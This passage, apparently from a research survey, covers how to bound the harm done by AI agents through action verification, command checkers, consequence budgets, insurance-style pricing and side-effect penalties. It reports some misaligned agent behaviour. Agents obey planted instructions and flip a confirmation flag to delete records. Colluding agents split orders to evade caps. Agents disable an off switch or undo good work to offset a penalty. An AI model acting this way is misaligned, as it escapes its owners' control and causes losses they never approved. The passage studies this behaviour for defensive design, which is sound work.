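| Exit code right, all 700 scripts | 91% | 77% |
| Exit code right, 612 scripts that succeeded | 97% | 88% |
| Exit code right, 13 scripts that ended in an error | 31% | 8% |
| Exit code right, 75 scripts that ran out of time or memory | 49% | 1% |

The 91% accuracy is only slightly better than the 87% that would come from predicting success every time, since 612 of the 700 scripts succeeded. Both models leaned towards predicting success, which is the wrong bias for a safety check. They also underestimated running times in 95% of cases.

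Authorization doesn't require an exact match, because a wrong time of day in the printed text rarely matters. But some of the errors came from facts the models could not have learned in training. When the result depended on the outside environment, such as whether a network connection existed, the models got the text exactly right only 5% and 11% of the time. Likewise, a model that sees only the rental firm's command and the user's request could easily predict that 40 test bookings will disappear, because nothing it has read mentions the 12 customers.

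The remedy is to let the model look. Oh, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents*, designed a procedure called BlackSwan for agents that act by writing code. For the rental firm, it would work like this:

1. The agent proposes the deletion, and the software holds it.
2. The model states what it expects, such as "this removes the test bookings and nothing else".
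3. Before looking at any new data, the model lists specific ways this could be wrong. One is that real addresses also contain "test".
4. The model checks each suspicion with actions that change nothing, such as listing the matching addresses.
5. It finds the 12 customers, so the software withholds the command and the agent writes a narrower one.

Oh and colleagues argue that looking for evidence against an action works better than looking for support. An agent splitting a dinner bill, for example, might look only for support, confirming the amount and the guest list but missing a message from a guest who cancelled. The model lists possible problems before checking them so that it can't choose only those that are easy to dismiss.

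On 417 hard tasks in AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday apps, BlackSwan completed 84.7%, compared with 69.8% for the best earlier method and 58.4% for the same agent without checks. These figures measure finished tasks, not prevented harm, although AppWorld's tests check for unintended changes. BlackSwan lets an action go ahead if a suspicion can't be settled beforehand. If the agent couldn't find out whether the firm's software sends cancellation notices, BlackSwan would not block the deletion for that reason.

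Other systems predict less. *DreamGuard* (2026) keeps a compact running estimate of risk. POLAR, the reversibility check by Kang and colleagues, evaluates an action's intended effect but doesn't simulate the full state that would follow. *SafePred* (2026) predicts both short-term and long-term risks, and its failures show that such a guard is limited by the quality of its reasoning and of the safety policy it applies.

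### Misses and false alarms

Software can try to recognise dangerous commands without predicting their full results. In *CARE*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a system of the same name on 220 dangerous and 329 safe terminal commands. It uses fixed rules for clear cases and a language model for the rest.

| Method | Dangerous commands caught | Safe commands blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Simple text patterns | 17.3% | 0% |
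| A more detailed set of rules | 57.3% | 0.3% |
| A language model as judge | 67.3% | 11.3% |
| Granite Guardian, a safety model | 82.3% | 45.9% |
| CARE | 75.9% | 0.9% |

CARE missed 53 of the 220 dangerous commands and blocked three safe ones. Its language model caught no dangerous commands that its rules had missed, but reduced the number of safe commands blocked from six to three.

Dangerous commands are much rarer in everyday work than in this test, so false alarms matter more. Suppose an agent runs 10,000 commands, ten of them dangerous. At the rates in the table, Granite Guardian would catch about eight of the ten and block nearly 4,600 safe commands. CARE would also catch about eight, with around 90 false alarms. An owner who had to review thousands of false alarms would probably stop reading them. In a separate test with 300 tasks, an agent working over several steps completed 65.3%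 of them without Granite Guardian and 49.3% with it.

The judges in this comparison were fairly small models, so stronger ones might do better. More careful reading also helps. In *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon read tools' source code and decided which tools were destructive, and a third model settled disagreements. The final labels matched those of human reviewers for 51 of the 56 tools on which the reviewers were confident. All five errors were non-destructive tools labelled as destructive. This is encouraging for labelling tools in advance, though the sample is small.

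Neither test measures whether an action is right for the task. CARE receives the command and some information about file locations, but not the user's request. If a user asks an agent to delete one folder and the agent deletes another, the command may look no more dangerous than the correct one.

### What no checker can decide

Perfect prediction is impossible in general, however good the model. Rice's theorem states that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, such as deleting the bookings table, unless all programs have that property or none do.

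The proof uses the halting problem. For any program M, we can write a script that simulates M and deletes the bookings table if M finishes. A perfect checker could tell whether the script deletes the table, so it could also tell whether M finishes. Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that for every program. *SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025) uses the same argument to prove that nobody can determine in general whether an agent will ever break a given set of permissions.

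The conclusion that an agent's risk cannot be assessed beforehand goes too far. The theorem rules out a perfect checker for all programs, but a checker can still be right about many of them. For example, an ordinary deletion command always finishes, and the database can count the rows it matches before deleting them. The theorem's limit matters more when an agent submits a long script whose later steps depend on what the earlier ones find. Even then, a server can refuse a forbidden deletion when the script attempts it, without having predicted the attempt.

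There is a similar limit on predicting whether someone can gain a right. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) described a computer system as a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each resource, and the rights in the cells. Commands change the table, for example by giving another user the right to read a file or by adding a column for a new file. A right leaks if some sequence of commands puts it into a cell that didn't have it. They proved that no procedure can decide, for every such system, whether a given right can leak. Their proof uses the table as the memory of an arbitrary program and arranges the commands so that the right leaks only if the program finishes.

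The question can be answered in systems where nobody can create new users or resources, because the table of rights then has a finite number of possible states and a program can in principle search them all. An agent that starts sub-agents and passes rights to them may break this restriction.

Least privilege also involves an undecidable question, since no algorithm can determine in every case which rights an agent might eventually obtain. But a server doesn't need that answer to authorize an action, because it can always look up whether the agent currently has the required right. Impact-based authorization requires a forecast for every action, so undecidability is a more frequent problem for it.

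### Safe bounds and the work they refuse

A checker can avoid the limit by bounding an action's effects instead of predicting them exactly. It finds a set of effects, B, that is sure to include all the real ones, E, and allows the action only if every effect in B is acceptable. Since E ⊆ B, no allowed action has an unacceptable effect. But B may include effects that would never happen, so the checker can refuse harmless actions. By Rice's theorem, any checker that always gives an answer and never allows a harmful program must refuse some safe ones.

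For the rental firm, B might be "any booking". The checker would then refuse the command even if it matched only test bookings.

Yao and colleagues estimated the effects of such caution for MCP tools. They paired 269 destructive tools with 25 applications that run agents. In 60.7% of the pairs, the application's default settings did not enforce human approval. That share would fall to 5.4% if every application asked for approval before using any tool not labelled read-only or non-destructive. The remaining pairs involved destructive tools that were labelled safe, so the rule's protection depends on accurate labels. The rule would also require approval for 82.6% of the harmless tools that an automatic filter had flagged as possibly destructive, up from 32.5%.

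The tools themselves could instead ask the user to confirm the action, and refuse to run until the user did. No destructive tool would then run without approval, but 71.0% of the pairs would end in a refusal, mostly because the applications don't pass these requests on to the user.

Statistical guarantees have a similar cost. In a simulation, Zhang and colleagues scored the harm from each action between 0 and 1 and tried to certify a limit on the average harm from actions that ran without any check. To be safe, they added a margin to the measured average:

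margin = √(ln(K/δ) / 2n)

Here n is the number of recorded unchecked actions, K is the number of cut-off points the software tried, and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee is wrong. With K = 20, δ = 0.1 and about 27,600 recorded actions, the margin was about 0.010. The policy's true average harm was 0.0048, but the method could certify the policy only for limits of about 0.015 or more. The guarantee also assumes that future actions resemble the recorded ones, which may not be true for an open-ended agent.

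An owner can also enforce a limit without predicting an action's consequences. The rental firm's database could cancel any deletion of more than 45 rows, which would stop this command. But the same limit would also stop a legitimate clean-up of 400 test bookings and allow the deletion of 12 real ones, because it depends only on the number of rows.

### Deciding in advance or at run time

Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, argues that accountable people must decide in advance which actions are reversible, which need review and which an agent may never take. They should record these decisions and revise them as conditions change. For example, an agent that defends a network might be allowed to isolate a computer temporarily but need an operator's approval for a permanent change. Someone is then responsible for each rule, and a planted instruction can't change it.

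The opposing argument is that people can't foresee enough. Oh and colleagues point out that it is hard to know in advance which facts will matter to an action later in a task. Nobody at the rental firm would have written a rule about the word "greatest". Shi, Du and colleagues note that an agent with permission to read email might use it to summarise meeting notes or to collect password reset links, depending on what it has just read. They propose dividing a trust score for the agent's current state by a risk score for the action. The software would allow the action if the result was high, ask the user if it was in the middle, and refuse if it was low. The difficulty would then be in estimating both scores correctly.

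People and run-time software can each predict part of an action's consequences. Zhang and colleagues give each tool a severity score in advance, based on facts such as whether it can move money, and multiply it at run time by a factor for the size of the action, such as the number of records. For example, the owner of a bookings database knows roughly how bad a wrong deletion would be, and a query can count the rows affected.

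Their simulation gives some support to fixing severity in advance. It compared several ways of choosing which actions to check, using the same amount of computing, and counted how many 20-action runs had at least one serious failure. Checking the actions most likely to be wrong left 14.75% of runs with such a failure, compared with 5.82% when actions were ranked by p × c and 4.38% when they were ranked by severity alone. This measure favoured severity alone because it counted only failures with severe consequences, and p × c did slightly better on average harm. The simulation also assumed that human approval removes 96% of failures, whereas the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment refused only 13.6% of the dangerous commands inserted into their sessions.

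The agent shouldn't be able to approve its own forecast. In one of Yao and colleagues' tests, a tool deleted a record only if the call included a confirmation setting. When models tried to follow a planted instruction to delete a record, they turned the setting on and completed the deletion in 127 of 169 attempts, although the instruction never mentioned the setting.

A sensible rule would let a model's forecast add a check but not remove one that people had required. A direct measurement could be allowed to remove one. The rental firm might decide in advance that an agent can delete up to 50 bookings without approval if a query confirms that they all belong to listed test accounts. The query would find the 12 customers, so the firm would not have to rely on a model's prediction about them. The firm would have no such rule for an unfamiliar tool, so the agent would have to ask before using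 it to change anything.

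## Which unit a consequence budget should use, and how large it should be

The car rental firm's limit of 50 test bookings works because it only has to count bookings. An open-ended agent might also buy parts, restart a server and email customers in the same afternoon. To cap the total harm from these actions, the owner needs a unit that can measure the harm from each. The owner must then decide how many units the agent may use and how often to refill the budget.

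### What each unit leaves out

Suppose an agent at a manufacturing firm makes one of these mistakes.

| Mistake | Number of actions | Money at face value | Residual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders $20,000 of standard parts, which the supplier takes back for a $1,000 fee | 1 | $20,000 | $1,000 |
| Orders $20,000 of custom parts, which nobody else can use | 1 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Emails the customer list to a stranger | 1 | $0 | Unknown |

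Counting actions is easy, but it treats all three mistakes alike. It also favours large actions over small ones, since a single $40,000 order uses half as much of the budget as two $20,000 orders.

Payment caps use face value, which is nearly as easy to measure. But face value still treats the standard and custom parts alike, and it doesn't count the email at all.

Residual loss distinguishes between the two orders and is closest to what the owner cares about. But someone has to estimate it before the agent acts, including how much the firm could recover.

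Abstract points let an owner compare harms that have no price. *The Controllability Trap* (2026) proposes an "irreversibility budget" for military agents, in which each action gets a score from 0 to 1 for how irreversible it is. The agent keeps a running total and needs a person's authorization to continue once the total reaches a limit that the commander sets for the mission. Scores like these can rank actions sensibly, but adding them up implies an exchange rate. If a missile launch scores 1.0 and a lost drone scores 0.1, losing ten drones uses as much of the budget as one launch. It is also hard to know whether a budget of 3 points is generous or strict.

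Keeping a separate account for each kind of harm avoids the need for an exchange rate between them. An owner might allow $5,000 of losses, an hour of downtime and no disclosed customer records, and let the agent act only if the action fits within every account. The owner then has to set several limits instead of one. The agent might also use up all the accounts on the same day, and a firm that could survive either a $5,000 loss or an hour of downtime might not survive both.

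### The Irreversibility Budget

*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026), by two of the Atomix researchers, contains the most detailed design that uses residual loss. It addresses fleets of agents, where each agent can stay within its own limit while the fleet as a whole loses far more than its owner can accept.

In one simulation, 50 purchasing agents worked for the same company. Each agent could spend up to $50,000 per order, and a typical order was about $15,000. The company would tolerate losing $250,000 in a trading day. Together, the agents normally proposed about 24 orders a day. Then a supplier's price alert gave them all a reason to buy at once, and they proposed about 125 more.

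The company could recover 75% of an order's value on average, but the share varied at random. The software therefore counted 52% of each order's value against the budget, an amount that the loss would stay within 95% of the time.

Each order goes through four steps:

1. An agent proposes an order. Software outside the agent works out what kind of action it is from the tool and the request, so a compromised agent can't pass off a final purchase as refundable. If the software doesn't recognise the action, it uses the highest charge that could apply.
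2. The software looks up the charge, c.
3. It checks the accounts of the agent, the agent's workflow and the whole company. It refuses the order if, in any of them, the charges already committed or reserved plus c would exceed the budget.
4. Otherwise, it reserves c in all three accounts at once.

The software returns the charge if someone cancels the order or undoes it. Otherwise, the charge stays in the accounts until the budget refills.

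A $50,000 order uses 0.52 × $50,000 = $26,000 of a $250,000 budget. Nine such orders use $234,000. A tenth would bring the total to $260,000, so the software refuses it. The nine orders have a face value of $450,000, and the company would lose $112,500 on them on average.

When the agents had only their individual caps, the software approved every order, and in each of the 300 runs the company lost more than it could tolerate. The average loss was $600,000, which is 2.4 times the tolerance. With the shared budget, no run's loss exceeded the tolerance, and the average loss was about $120,000.

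The difference between individual caps and a shared budget grew with fleet size. Individual caps were enough for ten agents, but with a thousand agents, losses reached $12 million, 48 times the same tolerance. The shared budget kept average losses at about $120,000 for every fleet size.

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler also tried stopping the fleet once its losses reached the tolerance. This worked almost as well when the company learned of losses instantly, but when it learned of them only after a delay as long as the price alert, losses reached 2.2 times the tolerance.

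A shared budget also limits an attacker who splits a large purchase into small ones. In one test, colluding agents tried to place $1.5 million in orders, each below the individual cap. The caps let all of the orders through, while the budget stopped the attack at $459,000 however finely the agents split them, but the attack still used nearly the whole budget. Limiting each agent to 5% of the budget reduced the amount to $200,000. When 40 agents colluded, the shared budget still kept the company's losses within its tolerance.

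These results follow partly from arithmetic, because a running total can't exceed its cap if the software refuses every action that would take it over. The charges were also correct by design, and incorrect charges are a harder test of the budget.

### When the charges are wrong

Halving every charge caused the company to exceed its loss tolerance in 32% of runs. At half the charge, the same budget allows about $960,000 of orders, which lose $240,000 on average. That average is so close to the $250,000 tolerance that ordinary variation often pushes the loss over it.

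Mohammadi and Bindschaedler recommend erring on the side of charges that are too high, because these do less damage than charges that are too low and someone is more likely to notice them. When they made the charges four times too high, the agents could carry out only 5% of the purchases they proposed, by value. An owner would soon hear about that, but would see no problem with a charge that was too low until losses occurred.

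Wrong labels were worse than wrong amounts. When colluding agents' transfers were mislabelled as refundable, the attackers moved $1.0 million and the company exceeded its tolerance in 77% of runs. The software is supposed to assign the labels itself to prevent this, but whoever writes its rules can still make a mistake.

Charges that were correct can also become too low during a shared event. If the price alert turns out to be false and every agent tries to return its goods to the same suppliers at once, the suppliers may refuse many of the returns. When the share the company could recover fell from 75% to 25% during the alert, losses exceeded the tolerance in 59% of runs, even though the accounts showed everything within budget. Raising the charges during the alert helped only if the software reacted quickly. If it took a tenth of the alert's length to react, losses still exceeded the tolerance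 in 39% of runs, and if it took a fifth, the higher charges made no difference.

Residual loss is worth this trouble when an agent's actions differ a lot. On a mixture of refundable and final purchases, agents with a budget in residual loss completed 1.8 times as much business as agents with a cap on face value. As the purchases became more alike, the ratio fell to 1.2. An owner whose agents all buy on similar terms could therefore use face value, which is much harder to get wrong.

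### How large the budget should be

The obvious size for the budget is the largest loss the owner can tolerate. In the simulation, a budget of $250,000 allowed every routine order before the alert and 14% of the orders during it. Halving the budget still allowed 93% of routine orders. Doubling the original budget led to losses above the tolerance in 33% of runs, even though the average loss with that budget was less than half the tolerance. Halving the charges had almost the same result, as expected, since the two changes have the same effect.

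Different jobs need very different budgets. In *Insuring Every Action*, Chen (2026) measured this by replaying agents' proposed actions against budgets of different sizes. Chen gave more weight to more serious actions and found the smallest budget that allowed half of the weighted total.

| Work | Budget needed, in reserve units |
|---|---|
| Customer refunds | 289 |
| Online retail | 576 |
| Airline bookings | 1,014 |
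| Database maintenance | 6,457 |

The largest is 22 times the smallest. These are only four test environments, and the amounts depend on how Chen priced the actions, but the gap is a problem for an open-ended agent that might handle both refunds and databases. A budget large enough for the databases would hardly restrict the refunds. A separate budget for each kind of work would avoid this.

The database tests also show that a budget large enough to cover a destructive action can end up permitting it. Deleting a whole table used about 6,400 units. No agent deleted a table with a budget of 6,250, but with 6,500, agents did so in 53% of runs, and the average loss rose from $227 to $947. With no budget, it was about $1,075. An owner who chose 6,500 so that agents could do many small jobs would also have allowed them to delete a table. The budget therefore also needs a ceiling, like the hard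 boundary in Fuzzy MLS.

### When to refill it

A budget of $250,000 a day permits up to $62.5 million of charges over 250 trading days. If it refills at midnight, the fleet can also use $250,000 just before midnight and another $250,000 just after. A rolling period, which always counts the last 24 hours, prevents this but doesn't prevent slow losses that continue for weeks.

A longer budget period limits slow losses, but if agents use up the budget early, work stops for longer. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler tested an attack spread over three periods, and 72% of it got through because the budget refilled each time. They added an account covering all three periods, with a fixed limit of 1.5 times the tolerance. Depending on demand, it either stopped ordinary work or made no difference, so an owner would need to set the limit for the longer period from records of how much the agents normally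 use.

Even a short period can leave ordinary work waiting. Once the price alert had used up the day's budget, routine orders had to wait for the refill. Two changes helped:

- Limiting each workflow to 60% of the company's budget protected the others. When one workflow misbehaved, the rest completed 89% of their work, up from 48%.
- A person could approve up to 50 extra actions per period. This restored 93% of the work after the alert and added $75,000 of exposure.

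The extra $75,000 came from a separate account, and the simulation did not count approved losses as exceeding the tolerance. The company would still bear those losses, so an owner should include the allowance for exceptions when deciding how much the fleet may lose.

### Agents that fail together

The simulation assumes that one event can make many agents act alike. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler looked for this in 38,452 recorded runs from two public benchmarks. In one benchmark, agents doing different tasks came across the same planted instruction. On average, 84% of the agents that met a given instruction took the same kind of outside action, and the share was at least 48% for every instruction. In the other benchmark, what agents did depended mainly on their task and much less on which agent was doing it.

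This evidence is limited because the study sorted actions by broad verbs such as "send" and "create", so two agents could match without doing the same harm. Benchmarks also deliberately give many agents the same task, so although the recordings show that agents respond alike to the same situation, they don't show how often a company's agents all face the same one.

Other research suggests that AI models also make the same mistakes. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured how often agents were wrong about the same forecasting questions. The correlation between the errors of two agents using the same model was 0.679, where 0 means no connection and 1 means that they always err together. If every pair in a group of n agents has a correlation of ρ, the group is worth

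n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent agents. Ten agents with a correlation of 0.679 are worth about 1.4. A thousand are worth only 1.5, so adding copies hardly spreads the risk.

Mixing models helps a little. The correlation between different models was 0.396, which makes ten agents equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that using several models does not fully solve the problem, because their errors overlap. These figures are for wrong answers, and the correlation might be higher or lower for harmful actions.

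A shared failure can dominate the risk even if it is rare. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, give a formula for this. Suppose a shared failure, such as a faulty model update, happens with probability q. The average loss per agent is then L₁ if it happens and L₀ if it doesn't. As the number of agents grows, the standard deviation of the loss per agent (a measure of how far it typically strays from its average) approaches

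√(q(1 − q)) × (L₁ − L₀)

and not zero. With q = 1%, L₁ = $10,000 and L₀ = $100, the average loss is $199 per agent and the standard deviation is about $985, however many agents there are. An owner of a thousand agents who budgeted for slightly more than the average would be fine 99% of the time and lose about $10 million the rest of the time.

### Why percentile charges may not add up

Even if agents fail independently and every charge is correct, adding up percentiles can give the wrong total. An action with a 4% chance of losing $100,000 and a 96% chance of losing nothing has a 95th-percentile loss of $0.

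Now suppose an agent takes two such actions, and their outcomes are independent. The chance that at least one goes wrong is

1 − 0.96² = 7.84%

which is more than 5%, so the 95th-percentile loss for the two together is $100,000. A budget that charged each action its own percentile would record $0 + $0 = $0. It would also allow a hundred of these actions at no charge, although the owner would lose $400,000 on average.

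Finance has the same problem, because banks have long measured risk by percentiles, which they call value-at-risk. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a good measure of risk should have. The important one for budgets is subadditivity. If ρ(X) is the measured risk of a loss X, then for any two losses

ρ(X + Y) ≤ ρ(X) + ρ(Y)

so adding up separate charges never understates the total. Value-at-risk does not always satisfy this. One of the four researchers, Heath, in a talk also called *Coherent Measures of Risk*, pointed out that a firm therefore can't use value-at-risk to divide a risk limit among its activities. A consequence budget divides a limit among agents in just this way.

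Expected shortfall is a measure that does add up safely. At the 95% level, it is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. For one of the actions above, the worst 5% consists of the 4% in which the owner loses $100,000 and another 1% in which nothing is lost, so the expected shortfall is

(4% × $100,000 + 1% × $0) / 5% = $80,000.

For the two together, both fail in 0.16% of cases, and the other 4.84% of the worst cases have one failure:

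(0.16% × $200,000 + 4.84% × $100,000) / 5% = $103,200.

The separate charges add up to $160,000, which is more than enough. *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* proves that separate charges are always enough for any two losses with finite averages, even correlated ones. According to *Expected Shortfall and Beyond* (Tasche, 2002), expected shortfall is also the smallest measure that has all four properties, depends only on the probabilities of the losses, and never falls below value-at-risk.

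Chen instead solves the problem by keeping percentiles and dividing the permitted chance of error among the actions. If the owner accepts a 5% chance that losses exceed the charges, and the agent will take two actions, each charge can have at most a 2.5% chance of being too low. Each charge is therefore the action's 97.5th-percentile loss, which is $100,000. The chance that at least one charge is too low is at most 2.5% + 2.5% = 5%, whether or not the actions are related.

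| Way of charging | Charge per action | Total for two |
|---|---|---|
| 95th percentile | $0 | $0 |
| Expected shortfall | $80,000 | $160,000 |
| Percentile with the error divided | $100,000 | $200,000 |

Safer ways of setting the charge let agents do less within the same budget. In the purchasing simulation, using expected shortfall would raise the charge from 52% to about 60% of an order's value, so eight $50,000 orders would fit instead of nine. Dividing a 5% error among 100 orders would raise the charge to about 79%, so six would fit.

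Giving up one order in nine seems well worth it for the purchasing fleet. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler used value-at-risk because operators know it and it takes little compute to simulate, but their design would also work with expected shortfall.

Expected shortfall accounts for orders going wrong together, but it would not by itself fix the failure in which a shared event cut recovery. Estimates based only on quiet days understate how bad each order could be, so they also need to draw on bad days, either recorded or imagined. Under any of these methods, a rare disaster that nobody has included is not counted against the budget.

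### Pricing each action like an insurer

Insurers already charge money for uncertain losses, and three research groups have applied their methods to agents. Chen charges an action for the risk it adds compared with a safer alternative fixed in advance. Instead of sending an email, for example, the agent could save a draft. The charge is

(risk if the agent acts) − (risk if it takes the safer alternative)

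and if this doesn't fit within the budget, the software takes the safer alternative or asks a person. The contract names the alternative in advance, so an operator can't lower the charge by choosing a riskier one to compare with.

Chen's scheme also shows how small exemptions add up. In one test, a $500 refund had a charge of 675 units and exceeded a budget of 500. But coupons of up to $50 were free, so an agent could give the same customer ten of them and pay out $500 at no charge. Chen closed this gap by charging for the customer's running total. If E is the total so far, the charges must add up to

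1.5 × (E − 50)

once E passes $50, so ten $50 coupons also come to 675. In a companion paper, *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), Chen proves that splitting never lowers the total under such a rule. Each action is charged the increase in the running charge, so the steps always add up to the same amount.

The agent could still hand out seven coupons, worth $350, before the budget stopped it. The final version therefore adds up the value of the whole set before issuing any coupons, and refuses all ten. This works only if the software identifies the coupons as one set. If an agent spread them over ten customers' accounts, each account's total would start from zero unless the owner had linked the accounts.

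Hua, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Trust*, propose that an insurer cover the customer's money while an agent handles it. The company that provides the agent puts up collateral, which it loses if the agent fails. The insurer charges

premium = p × (amount at risk − collateral) × (1 + λ)

where p is the estimated chance of failure and λ is a margin. With $1,000 at risk, $300 of collateral and a 10% chance of failure, the premium is $70 with no margin and $77 with a margin of 10%.

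In a simulation of 5,000 transactions, an insurer that added no margin to the expected payout went broke, even though it knew the true chance of failure. A premium equal to the expected payout breaks even only on average, so bad luck can cause a loss. A margin of 10% kept the insurer solvent, but raising the margin from zero to 100% cut the share of transactions with cover from 45% to 13%. A consequence budget needs a similar cushion between the expected loss and the amount the owner can afford to lose.

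Low prices also led the insurer to take on more risk. When it failed to recognise any of the risky transactions, cover became so cheap that customers bought it for 82% of transactions, and the insurer's losses grew to about 48 times what they had been with accurate estimates and no margin. An agent that tries to finish a task using as little of its budget as possible might similarly favour actions that its owner has counted too lightly against that budget.

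Xu and colleagues argue that the premium should depend on the customer, the task and what the agent does, because the same command can be harmless on a test system and ruinous at a bank. Their premium is the expected loss plus a margin and a multiple of the expected shortfall. In a simulated set of customers, charging everyone the same premium for the same AI product was wrong by an average of $17,700 per task, and low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000. Pricing by customer, task and actions cut the average error to $569. The losses came from the researchers' own rules, since no insurer has published enough claims to check them against, so the comparison is better evidence of which information matters than of what the right premiums are.

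Better prices didn't prevent any losses. In a separate test on 1,000 recorded coding runs, the expected shortfall fell by 72% when the software also used its estimates to decide which tasks needed a check first. A consequence budget has the advantage of blocking the action instead of paying for the damage.

All these methods need records of similar work, which an open-ended agent may not have. Xu and colleagues conclude that an insurer can price a defined role, such as compliance review, where the tasks and permissions are limited enough to compare cases, but can't price a general-purpose agent as such. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) likewise advises insurers to ask how open-ended the agent's use is.

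This weakens one of the main arguments for consequence budgets, that they free the owner from listing an agent's permissions in advance. An owner can still set a budget for an agent with no track record by deducting deliberately large amounts for its actions, and can reduce the deductions for each kind of work as evidence builds up. But at first, most unfamiliar actions would use too much of the budget, and the agent would have to ask for approval about as often as it would with narrow rights.

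Some harms have no agreed price. Hua and colleagues give privacy, defamation and psychological harm as examples. An owner could count disclosed records in a separate account, but one person's medical history may matter more than a thousand delivery addresses.

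## What research on penalising side effects found

A consequence budget has to assign a value or a count to each kind of harm. AI safety researchers once hoped to avoid this by measuring an agent's impact on the world in general. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues suggested penalising an agent for changing its environment, or giving it a limited "budget" of impact. Most of the follow-up work, from 2018 to 2021, used small simulated worlds and agents far simpler than today's. It is still useful because it shows how agents behave when a rule about harm leaves something out.

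### Reward minus a penalty

These researchers used reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries out actions and learns to choose those that bring the most reward. If a designer rewards an agent for crossing a room quickly and forgets to mention the vase in its path, the agent may learn to walk through the vase. Nobody can list everything an agent should leave alone, so the designer subtracts a penalty for change of any kind:

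total reward = task reward − β × d(s, s′)

Here s is the current state of the world, s′ is the baseline the designer compares it with, and d measures the distance between them. The weight β determines how large the penalty for a change is.

A penalty is more flexible than a ban. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) give the example of an agent that has to break eggs to make an omelette. The reward for the omelette can outweigh the penalty for breaking the eggs, but the few seconds saved by walking through a vase don't outweigh the penalty for breaking it. Every such penalty requires a baseline and a measure of deviation from it, and the paper treats these as separate choices.

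### Measuring how much has changed

The simplest measure is whether the agent can still return to the baseline. This gives breaking one vase the same penalty as breaking a hundred, so once the agent has taken an irreversible step that its task requires, further damage adds no penalty. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, demonstrated this with a puzzle in which an agent collects coins from among boxes that can get stuck against a wall. The coins disappear when the agent takes them, so it can never return to the starting state. An agent rewarded for staying able to return got two boxes stuck in one version of the puzzle and three in another, the same numbers as an agent with no safeguard.

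Relative reachability is a graded measure. It averages the agent's loss of access over all N states that the world could be in:

d = (1/N) × Σ max(R(s′, x) − R(s, x), 0)

R(s, x) measures how easily the agent can get from state s to state x. It is 1 if the agent is already there, 0 if it can never get there, and smaller the more steps it needs.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed attainable utility preservation (AUP), which uses tasks instead of states. The designer chooses some extra tasks, and Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could still earn on task i if it took action a in state s. The penalty for the action is

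λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, nothing)

where "nothing" means that the agent does nothing for one step, and λ is the weight. The extra tasks can be random. Breaking equipment makes many tasks harder, probably including the ones the designer cares about but forgot to specify. In small tests, five random tasks were enough.

For example, suppose a vase can be on a table, on the floor or broken. The agent can move it between the table and the floor in one step, or break it in one step, and nobody can mend it. Each step needed to get from one state to another multiplies R by 0.9. The vase starts on the table and would stay there if the agent did nothing.

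| State to reach | If the agent does nothing | If it moves the vase to the floor | If it breaks the vase |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the table | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| On the floor | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Broken | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |

Relative reachability counts only decreases. Moving the vase scores 0.1 / 3 = 0.03, and breaking it scores (1 + 0.9) / 3 = 0.63. If AUP's three extra tasks are to reach each of these states, the table also gives the values of Q. AUP counts increases too and divides the total by 1 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 2.8. The penalty is 0.2 / 2.8 = 0.07 times λ for moving the vase and 2 / 2.8 = 0.71 times λ for breaking it.

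Now suppose breaking the vase saves time worth 0.45 in task reward. The agent moves the vase if λ is above 0.7 and breaks it if λ is below that.

Turner and colleagues penalised gains in ability as well as losses, to discourage an agent from disabling its off switch. Doing so lets the agent keep abilities it would otherwise have lost, so a measure that counts only losses does not penalise it. In their experiments, an agent penalised only for losses disabled the switch, while one using full AUP left it alone and also passed four other small tests. Krakovna and colleagues note that penalising gains can also discourage useful changes.

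### Three baselines and the mistakes each one causes

The most obvious baseline is the state of the world when the agent started. But measuring against it counts changes made by other people too, which gives the agent a reason to stop them. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a simulated restaurant where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. The agent only had to reach a certain square, which it could do just as quickly without touching the sushi. With the starting state as the baseline, it took the sushi off the belt under either graded measure, because the customer eating it would change the world irreversibly.

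A second option is to compare the world with how it would be if the agent had never acted. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But this inaction baseline can lead to offsetting, where the agent undoes its own good work. In another test, a vase was heading for the end of a belt, where it would fall and break, and the agent earned 50 points for taking it off. Without the agent, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. Suppose the penalty for this is 1 point per step and 18 steps remain. The agent would lose 18 points by leaving the vase safe, but might lose only two or three by putting it back on the belt to break. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight versions of the penalty with this baseline, and in five of them the agent collected its reward and put the vase back.

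Turner and colleagues proposed the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent is penalised once, when it rescues the vase. Afterwards, doing nothing leaves the vase safe, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back.

Some effects take time, so a designer using the stepwise baseline has to look ahead by simulating what would happen if the agent did nothing more after the action. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, an agent has two steps in which to disable its off switch. If the designer looks only one step ahead, disabling the switch at the first step has a penalty of 1, since the agent could still do it at the second. The penalty is 250 if disabling the switch is compared with the agent being off.

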